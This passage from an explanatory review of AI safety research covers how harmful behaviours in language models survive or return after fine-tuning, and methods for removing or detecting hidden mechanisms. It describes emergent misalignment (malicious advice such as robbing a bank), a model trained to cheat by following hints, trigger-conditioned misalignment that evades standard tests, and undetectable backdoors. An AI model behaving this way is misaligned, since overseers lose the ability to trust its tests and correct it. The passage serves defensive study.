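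Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. An ideal code for a text with probability p uses −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a kind of text well can also compress it well. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the safety data and D₃ the data from later fine-tuning. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, after an adjustment that makes them comparable. The theorem is

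dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where l = |D₃|/|D₂| and k = |D₁|/|D₂|

The vertical bars stand for the size of a data set, and Θ means that the two sides differ by at most a constant factor. Both γ₁ and γ₂ rise as D₃ grows, but γ₂ rises about k times as fast. The theorem assumes that D₃ is much smaller than D₂, which is much smaller than D₁.

Suppose a model learns from 3 trillion tokens in pretraining and then from 10,000 safety examples of 300 tokens each. The safety data contain 3 million tokens, so k, the ratio of pretraining data to safety data, is a million. Later fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of the same length adds 300,000 tokens, so l, the ratio of this new data to the safety data, is 0.1. If the fine-tuning raises γ₁ by 0.0000001, it raises γ₂ by about 0.1, apart from the constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and safety data to two springs joined end to end. The same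 force acts on both, but the weaker spring, which represents the safety data, stretches much further.

To test the idea, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline later slowed, as expected if the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour. In further tests, the initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

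The theorem describes only a model trained on all three data sets together, and it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. Developers train on the data sets in sequence, which can give the latest data far more influence than its share of the tokens would suggest. Data set size also can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues used the same number of safety examples each time and got different results depending on how the responses were written. Cao and colleagues found that 1,600 Alpaca examples usually weakened refusal, while 1,600 mathematics problems usually didn't.

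Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account in which content matters too. Each step of fine-tuning raises the scores of the tokens in the training text and lowers the scores of other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The content of the new data therefore pulls the model in some direction, while a second effect pushes it away from whatever it now does. In the simplest version of the theory, this second effect, the rebound, is

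F = −P₊ Σ aᵢ² + P₋ Σ bᵢ²

Here P₊ is the probability that the model's answer will be safe, and P₋ is the probability that it will be unsafe. For each possible next token i, aᵢ is its probability if the answer turns out to be safe, and bᵢ is its probability if the answer turns out to be unsafe. A negative F pushes the model away from safe answers.

Suppose P₊ is 0.9 and unsafe answers begin with one of ten equally likely tokens, so Σ bᵢ² is 0.1. If every safe answer begins with the same token, Σ aᵢ² is 1 and F is −0.89. If safe answers are also spread evenly over ten tokens, F is only −0.08. The rebound is therefore about 11 times as strong for a stock refusal, which fits the argument of Zhang and colleagues. By the same formula, a model that nearly always misbehaves should be easy to push back towards good behaviour.

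### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not occur when the training code was secure or when the insecure code was presented as educational.

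Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning, then raised each one in the original GPT-4o. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment. The latent with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responds in pretraining text to quotes from morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original model misaligned, and lowering it made the misaligned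 models behave better.

Wang and colleagues think that models learn many such characters from pretraining text. Strengthening a malicious one makes bad car advice more likely, which lowers the loss on the training examples, but it also brings out the character's other habits. The team chose the latents by studying models that were already misaligned, so the latents could be a by-product of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this possibility by identifying persona directions before any misaligned model existed, then comparing their effects with those of random directions.

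The result also extends beyond OpenAI's models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

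A small amount of further training reversed the broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, though, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original levels after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that the health advice mainly suppressed the spread of misbehaviour to other subjects.

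The toxic persona's activation could also rise before the model's behaviour changed. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the activation rose substantially while the misalignment score was still zero.

### Reactivated, forgotten or learned afresh?

A suppressed behaviour may return for three main reasons. Further training may reactivate a mechanism left intact by safety training, make the model forget the safety behaviour that suppressed the mechanism, or teach the bad behaviour from scratch. The first two can happen together, since a model that stops refusing would reveal any harmful ability it still had.

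When harmless fine-tuning brings back a suppressed behaviour, the most natural explanation is that the model has forgotten some of its safety training. The Alpaca dataset doesn't teach models to plan bank robberies, so a model that plans one after training on it must be using knowledge it already had. Cao and colleagues' findings suggest that the models lose much of their tendency to refuse but can still recognise harm.

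Forgetting explains emergent misalignment less well. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it had no safety training to forget. Before the experiment, it scored 7% on the misalignment test because of a few narrow problems. After training on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

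Safety training may still offer some protection. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of examples, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it. Vetter and colleagues found that misaligned fine-tuning weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, and strengthened malicious personas. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* explains the misalignment mainly as erosion of safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about the cause, and that some emphasise the intentions implied by the training examples or properties of the training process.

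If the later training data contain the bad behaviour, the model may be reactivating the old behaviour or learning it afresh. The best way to tell is to compare it with a model that never had the behaviour, as Jain and colleagues did with plot twists, but such a control is rarely available for a large model.

An easier substitute is to compare a model's second round of learning with its first. Huang and colleagues did this for safety training, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of generated text. Models relearned a behaviour faster than they had first learned it, even after other training had weakened it. But the first round may also teach something general, such as the format of the examples, which would speed up the second round even if the original mechanism were gone.

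In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. They measured how often a hint made the model switch from the right answer to the hinted one.

| Stage | Answers switched because of the hint |
|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% |
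| After 2,000 examples to teach cheating | 70.3% |
| After training on honest answers | 5.9% |
| After another 2,000 examples of cheating | 35.5% |

Cheating rose from 5.9% to 35.5% in the second round, whereas the original model reached 70.3% after its first 2,000 examples. This comparison is rough because the training settings may have differed between the two rounds, but it gives no sign of faster relearning, so the rise does not prove that the cheating mechanism survived. The slower return is also only weak evidence that the mechanism was removed, because training on honest answers had taught the model to resist hints, and the second round of cheating examples had to overcome that resistance.

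Training on unrelated data more directly rules out the possibility that the model learned the behaviour afresh. He and colleagues gave the model they had trained on honest answers 6,000 examples of general reasoning, which were not meant to teach cheating. The share of switched answers rose from 5.9% to 11.1%. That is an increase of about six questions in each test, and the model may have been returning to its original tendency to follow hints rather than to the cheating it had learned. One could test this by giving the same honest-answer and reasoning training to a copy that had never learned to cheat.

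Suppressed behaviours don't always return after unrelated training. He and colleagues also suppressed emergent misalignment in GPT-OSS-20B, and further training on the same reasoning examples had almost no effect on it.

### How long does the mechanism survive?

A suppressed behaviour can return only while the mechanism behind it remains usable. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their own text. They could still interpret those rules in a prompt for much longer, often for hundreds or thousands of times as many steps, but eventually this ability faded too.

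The two changes happen at different speeds because only one has a consistent direction. If every Adam step moves a weight in the same direction, the weight moves by about ηt in t steps, where η is the learning rate. If the directions are random, it typically moves by only about η√t. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, moving a weight by 0.01 takes about 100 steps in a consistent direction but about 10,000 in random directions. At 10⁻⁵, the same change takes about 1,000 consistent steps or a million random ones.

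The experiments matched this pattern. When Luo and colleagues changed the learning rate, η, the time needed to suppress the rules varied as 1/η, and the time needed to lose the ability to interpret them varied as 1/η². Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of this ability but left the suppression intact. This is further evidence that protecting a model's abilities can also preserve the mechanisms behind suppressed behaviour.

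Luo and colleagues found something similar in a small model trained on English and French. Fine-tuning on English alone stopped it from writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its internal representations of French deteriorated more slowly. When French text returned to its training soon after it had stopped writing French, it recovered the language almost immediately. Once the representations had deteriorated, it relearned French much less easily. In larger open models for writing code, the researchers saw this difference in speed only in some cases. They suggest that models with recoverable knowledge or abilities are at the stage where behaviour has changed but the representations have not yet decayed.

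### Retraining and retesting

A developer that controls a model's weights can still test the model after every change, retrain it if a bad behaviour has returned, and release it only when it passes. If the developer checks each version that people will use, the model doesn't have to stay safe through any possible future training. The quick reversal of emergent misalignment suggests that some repairs would need little training.

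Better training can also mean that a model needs repair less often. PEARL, a form of reinforcement learning developed by He and colleagues, starts a model partway through misbehaving answers and rewards it for recovering. They used it on a model with emergent misalignment, then trained the model on up to 18,000 more examples of insecure code. Its misalignment rate stayed below 2%, compared with 14.8% for a model they had corrected with examples of safe answers. But with the smaller model Qwen3-4B, training on honest answers held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new examples of cheating.

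Retesting could also become faster. Cao and colleagues found that their probe, applied just before the answer would begin, could roughly rank fine-tuned versions of a model by how much their refusal had weakened. The model doesn't have to write any answers, so a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could check many versions this way.

Such checks still depend on knowing what to look for. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common ways to prevent or correct emergent misalignment, including further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers. Models could then pass standard tests but become broadly misaligned again when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and the triggers were hard to predict. A developer who retrained a model and repeated the standard tests could therefore wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

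Frequent updates make the task harder because the developer would have to repeat the tests for old problems and also check for new ones after each round of training. A model that kept learning while in use would never have a final version to test.

Developers who release a model's weights lose control over its further training. He and colleagues note that people often continue to fine-tune such models after release. A hospital or a software company might weaken a model's refusals by accident and test only whether it does its new job well. Someone who wants the harmful behaviour has no reason to suppress it again, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

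## Can a mechanism be removed without being found first?

Developers can't retrain the copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so they want to release models with no harmful mechanism left to revive. Several methods aim to do this without developers having to list the mechanisms first. Some keep a mechanism from forming in the parts of the model that developers release, and others rebuild the model or change how people query it.

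### Leaving the knowledge out

The most direct method is to leave the relevant text out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. To filter the data, they first used a language model to list suspicious terms from about 24,000 relevant documents. About 91% of the training documents contained few enough of these terms to be kept. In one version, a small classifier judged some of the remaining documents, which added less than 1% to the computation used for training. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document, which removed 8% to 9% of the data.

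The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored close to chance when they had to rate each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues had first removed questions that were poorly suited to this format. For a separate multiple-choice test, they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. Guessing is a serious problem with the original test, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

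The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not improve their knowledge of biological threats. Training on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous text.

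Resistance to 10,000 training steps is less impressive in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also failed to stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied abstract. A model needs to be able to read a passage and answer questions about it for many harmless tasks, so filtering out one subject leaves that ability intact. An AI agent with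 a search tool could find such passages itself, although a person could often find them too.

Filtering seems to work less well for behaviours than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered models. They suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or willing to help with harmful requests. If so, filtering offers little protection against deception, which a model could learn from novels, history and news reports.

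### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Any filter makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of hazardous documents only at a setting where 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even at that setting, it would miss 20,000 of every million hazardous documents.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which part of a network learns from which text. Each training example comes with a mask, a set of numbers that multiply the gradients as they pass back through the network. A 1 lets a gradient through and a 0 blocks it. Developers can use masks to direct what a model learns about one topic into a small part of the network, then delete that part.

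Shilov, Cloud and colleagues called their version selective gradient masking. They reserved one attention head and 64 neurons in every layer for the unwanted topic, and treated the training text in three ways.

| Text | What happens during training | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | The whole network makes the prediction, but a mask blocks gradients to the ordinary weights | Reserved weights only |
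| Labelled as harmless | The reserved part is switched off | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | Training proceeds as usual | Both |

Switching off the reserved part on harmless text trains the rest of the network to work without it. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The method still works when some labels are missing because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved neurons have begun to specialise in a topic, unlabelled text on that topic also activates them and produces strong gradients in them. Most of the learning from that text therefore happens in those neurons, even without a mask. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues confirmed that unlabelled text on the unwanted topic mainly changed the reserved weights.

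To measure how much knowledge leaked into the ordinary weights, the researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leak was about 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. If they had filtered out the labeled Spanish instead, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabeled tokens. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

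The researchers then removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text it needed to return to the level of a model that had learned biology normally.

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
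| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The filtered models never trained on the articles, so they provide a control that studies of large models usually lack. The ratio R of a model's relearning time to that of the filtered models is about 0.15 for RMU and about 1 for masking. RMU therefore left most of the knowledge easy to recover, while masking came close to removing it. Some of masking's resistance to relearning may reflect a slightly weaker model overall.

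Masking made training 5% to 6% less efficient. A developer could also keep the complete model for trusted users, such as medical researchers, and release the version without the reserved part. But the tested models were too small to answer questions like those in WMDP, and nobody yet knows whether leaks keep shrinking in models thousands of times larger. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues expect their models, like those trained on filtered data, to use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

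### Copying only what the model does

Filtering and masking have to start before pretraining, but *distillation* can remove a mechanism from a finished model. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used distillation to show that a model's outputs reveal little about what it could quickly relearn.

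In one experiment, a small model was trained on English and Korean, and another on English alone. The bilingual model was then trained to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. By the usual standard this was perfect unlearning, yet the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since the bilingual model and the third model were trained to match the same outputs, the difference between them must have come from their starting weights.

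This suggests a two-step method. A developer first uses ordinary unlearning to suppress an ability, then distils the resulting model (the teacher) into a new model with random weights (the student). The student learns to do what the teacher does, while the suppressed ability stays in the teacher's weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods, removing Korean in one test and multiplication and division in another. Every student relearned the removed ability more slowly than its teacher, and some were nearly as slow as models trained on filtered data. Students did worse when the unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic test, RMU left its teacher with only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for the best method, and its student was also less resistant to relearning.

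Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it through distillation. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is a set of random weights, the student starts from

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

A larger α does more damage, and β sets the strength of the noise. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the original weights shrink to 40% of their size and the noise has 6% of its normal strength. More damage slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

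The results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied the method to WMDP with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and damaged it only mildly. Relearning slowed, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. A company with the full pretraining data could do more repair, but the cost would be much closer to that of training a new model.

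### Provoking mechanisms from the inside

*Latent adversarial training* tries to reach dormant mechanisms by changing the model's activations instead of its prompts. At each step, an algorithm searches for a small change δ to the activations h that makes the model misbehave. Training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well despite the change:

minimise over θ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ, h + δ)

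L is high when the model behaves badly, and r limits the size of the change.

This gets around the problem that an inactive neuron receives no gradient. For example, a simple neuron's weighted sum might be −2 on every safety example. If the search changes the neuron's inputs enough to raise the sum by 3, its activation becomes 1 and training can adjust it. Nobody needs to know which prompt would normally activate the neuron, or that the neuron matters.

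The search still needs a definition of misbehaviour. It may also find activations that no real prompt would produce, and miss a mechanism that only a larger or more complex change would trigger.

O'Brien and colleagues combined latent adversarial training with circuit breaking, searching for harmful changes in six layers at once. The combination resisted some prompt-based attacks better than circuit breaking alone, but the two performed about equally well overall. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid the effects of both, so in these experiments the combination suppressed dangerous knowledge without removing it.

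### Mechanisms that no efficient test can find

Some mechanisms may be impossible to find in practice, even for someone who has all of a model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain backdoors planted by a dishonest trainer. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

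One of their constructions uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature checker into the model. If some digits of an application form a valid signature for the rest, the checker overrides the model's decision and approves the loan. The bank could test applications for years without finding a valid signature by chance. Even with the model's weights, the bank might notice the checker but could not work out an input that triggers it.

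The theorem covers any model and assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. In the theorem, a test is "efficient" if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

In a stronger construction, the bank can't even tell whether there is a backdoor, although it has all the weights and the training data. This works only for special, simple networks, such as one that computes

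h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer does the same but draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern, so that adding the secret key to x shifts every term by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), all the terms change sign, and so does the answer.

The bank could distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones only by solving a problem at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can find such vectors for every lattice. A version for neural networks with ReLUs assumes instead that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph.

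Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. An efficient algorithm for the lattice problems would break the cosine construction but might not affect the signature construction. A flaw in one signature scheme would not refute the signature theorem, because cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function.

In a related theorem, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and has a gradient of exactly zero for every loss. The conversion adds enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on the output, so gradient descent cannot alter the network. They did not show that their best-hidden backdoors, those in the cosine and ReLU networks, can survive further training.

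*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) keeps the cryptographic assumptions but limits which attackers can exploit them. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. Suppose such an attacker uses 10,000 labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for when to misbehave. Because the training procedure learned the rule from 10,000 examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it.

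Experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theorem. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

This is mildly reassuring about ordinary training, in which nobody writes secret keys into the weights. But the defender in Kaneko's theorem already has examples of inputs that trigger the misbehaviour. Someone looking for an unknown mechanism has no such examples, and the theorem provides no way to get them. It also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

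### Removing a mechanism without detecting it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

Their approach builds on an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 27 + 58, the method picks a random number, such as 40. It has the program compute 27 + 40 and 58 − 40, then add the results, 67 and 18. If all three answers are right, the total is 85. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common total makes an error very unlikely. Tampering with the program's answer to 27 + 58 in particular would hardly matter, because the method almost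 never has the program compute that sum.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function. To find the answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random inputs on a straight line with x*, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from its outputs to x*. For instance, if the model outputs 7 at position 2 and 9 at position 3, the answer at position 1 should be 5. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. Whoever planted the backdoor could choose x* but could not corrupt the model's answers on most of the random inputs without making it visibly inaccurate.

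The theorem holds for every possible backdoor in a model that is accurate enough on average, including backdoors that no test can detect. The defender needs no access to the weights, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of input variables n. However, to guarantee answers within δ, the basic method requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 input variables, that limit is 20,000 times smaller than δ.

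For another class of functions, which includes decision trees of limited depth, the defender can build a new model. An algorithm uses the suspect model to find the few simple patterns that account for most of its answers. The defender keeps only the list of patterns and re-estimates the weight of each from fresh, trusted data. If the suspect model's overall accuracy is high enough, the list must include every pattern that matters, no matter how maliciously someone chose the model's answers to particular inputs.

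These guarantees depend on knowing the general form of the correct answers, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no such method can work for every possible distribution of data. This is a severe limitation for language models, because nobody knows a formula for a good answer to a question, or a way to split the question into random ones whose answers combine into the right reply. Correcting answers one at a time also leaves the hidden mechanism in the weights, so it protects only people who use the model through the correction procedure.

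### When defence is as easy as learning

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) instead examines whether a defender can tell if a particular input triggers a backdoor. It defines a game in which an attacker chooses a normal function f from some class of functions. An input x* is then picked at random, and the attacker produces a second function that gives a different answer at x* but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the altered function with x*, and has to say which.

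With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of success is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination of yes and no. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule labels 3 yes and 5 no. The more flexible the class, the rarer the altered inputs must be for the defence to work.

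The defender can win by training new functions and comparing them with the suspect one. Suppose that the attacker has altered one input in a million. A random sample of 200,000 inputs has about an 82% chance of containing none of the altered ones, so a new function trained on that sample will usually behave like the original, unaltered function. The defender trains many such functions on different samples. If most of them disagree with the suspect function about the input in question, that input is probably a trigger. For a neural network with billions of weights, though, d is probably so large that the guarantee is useful only if the altered inputs are far rarer than one in a billion.

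The exact version of this defence also takes too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, provided that one-way functions exist and that code can be obfuscated in a certain strong sense. Under these assumptions, an attacker can hide a change to a single answer so well that the defender does hardly better than guessing, even with the complete circuit and the triggering input.

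Decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions with an answer at the end of each path, are a more hopeful case. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one in a million random inputs follow a path of 30 questions or more, because each such path catches at most one input in 2³⁰. An exception that affects very few inputs usually requires a long path, so the defender can follow the suspicious input through the tree and count the questions, without learning the function again.

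Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computed its output. They hope a similar defence could catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being trained, by detecting a mechanism that is active on the current input but on hardly any others. But they had few examples of such defences, and they found a logical formula that defeats one simple version by spreading a rare exception over steps that each look common.

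The impossibility theorems may be too pessimistic about models trained in the ordinary way. Nobody deliberately obfuscates a model's mechanisms while training it, and Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits by accident, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network is hard to read in a looser sense. Developers also have the training data and the record of the training run, which the defender in the game lacks. But the successful defences may give too optimistic a picture, because the game protects the defender by choosing the trigger at random, and training offers no such protection.

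### What each method requires

None of these methods needs a list of mechanisms, but most need some other description of the harm or of the correct behaviour.

| Method | What developers must know in advance | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The topic, and how to recognise text about it | The model can still use information in a prompt |
| Gradient masking | The topic, with labels for a good share of the text about it | Tested only on small models |
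| Unlearning, then distillation | The topic, with a small labelled sample | Can cost most of a new training run |
| Latent adversarial training | What counts as misbehaviour | Later training can undo it |
| Self-correction | The general form of the correct answers | No known form fits language |
| Distillation alone | Nothing about the harm | The student loses rare skills and copies any misbehaviour that shows |

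The methods with the best evidence of removal all require someone to choose a topic first. They suit dangers that developers already worry about, such as biological weapons, but would do nothing about a mechanism that nobody had thought of.

Distillation without prior unlearning might do better there. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular date, and the text used for distillation never mentions that date, a student with random initial weights is never trained on the bad response. The mechanism could then disappear even if nobody suspected it existed. Lee, Foote and colleagues did not test this, and a teacher's exact probabilities might carry faint traces of a mechanism even when it seems inactive. The student would also lose rare facts and skills that did not come up during distillation, and would copy any misbehaviour the teacher showed on that text.

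Defences based on learning face a further problem if the mechanism arose from ordinary training and nobody planted it. Christiano and colleagues find such defences unsatisfying in that case because a similar learning process produced the mechanism. A student model trained on similar text with similar methods might develop the same mechanism.

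## Would suppressing every harmful mechanism be enough?

Suppose developers achieved full coverage by listing all of a model's mechanisms and making every harmful one inactive. The model could still do harm, because a harmful act can combine mechanisms that each have good uses. To write a convincing fraudulent email, for example, a model needs to know how banks address customers, how to persuade people and how to plan a few steps ahead. To help someone make a poison, it needs to know chemistry. Disabling chemistry, planning and persuasion would make the model much less useful.

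An inspector might therefore want to check combinations as well as single entries. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live latents, which form about 7 × 10¹³ pairs and 3 × 10²⁰ triples. At a million combinations a second, checking every pair would take a little over two years, and checking every triple about nine million years.

Most of these combinations never occur, because only a small fraction of latents is active at once. If 100 latents are active on each token, one token produces 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A billion tokens can produce at most 7% of the possible pairs and fewer than one in a million of the possible triples. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found many pairs of connected features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that were never active together across millions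 of tokens.

This makes ordinary behaviour much easier to survey, but an unusual prompt may still produce a combination that is absent from a billion tokens of ordinary text. A plan can also unfold over thousands of tokens, with different features active at each step. If an inspector finds a harmful combination of useful parts, switching off the parts is a poor remedy. The model has to respond to the combination, as it does when it refuses to design a bomb but agrees to design a bicycle.

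### Real connections and interference

Features can combine only if something connects them, so an inspector could examine connections instead of counting combinations. Superposition makes this harder. Suppose feature A adds to the model's activations along feature B's direction, which raises B by 1. If the direction of an unrelated feature C has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with B's, A also raises C by 0.2. Training never favoured a connection from A to C, but an inspector who calculates connections from the weights will find one.

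Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such side effects *interference weights*, as opposed to the real weights that the model uses. They studied a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then recovers them. Each feature should affect only itself, so 100 of the 10,000 connections are real and the other 9,900 are interference. When they trained a second network from a different random seed, the real connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference in one was unrelated to the interference in the other. In a more complicated network, some interference weights were as large as real ones, so an inspector could not remove all the interference by ignoring small connections.

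If safety researchers could ignore interference, they would have far fewer connections to check. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that researchers can ignore it, or at least that it matters much less for alignment than real weights do, but they are not fully convinced. They suggest that the answer may determine whether researchers can analyse a whole model at once instead of one prompt at a time. One reason for optimism is that a connection that never helped during training is unlikely to belong to a plan the model learned. However, interference still affects the output, and some researchers suspect that it helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Someone trying to jailbreak a model can exploit a connection whether or not training favoured it.

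Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights. They calculated about 331 million direct connections between its tokens, text positions and transcoder latents. In one example, the model had to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" promoted "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection could only make predictions worse, though other connections usually outweighed it.

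Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million connections, 17 times as many as the model has weights. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample lowered the loss on average, although most helped very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the connections, about eight million, provide 90% of the total benefit. They suspect that a better choice of units would give a shorter description. Their measures are averages over ordinary text, so they could miss a connection that matters only after a rare trigger.

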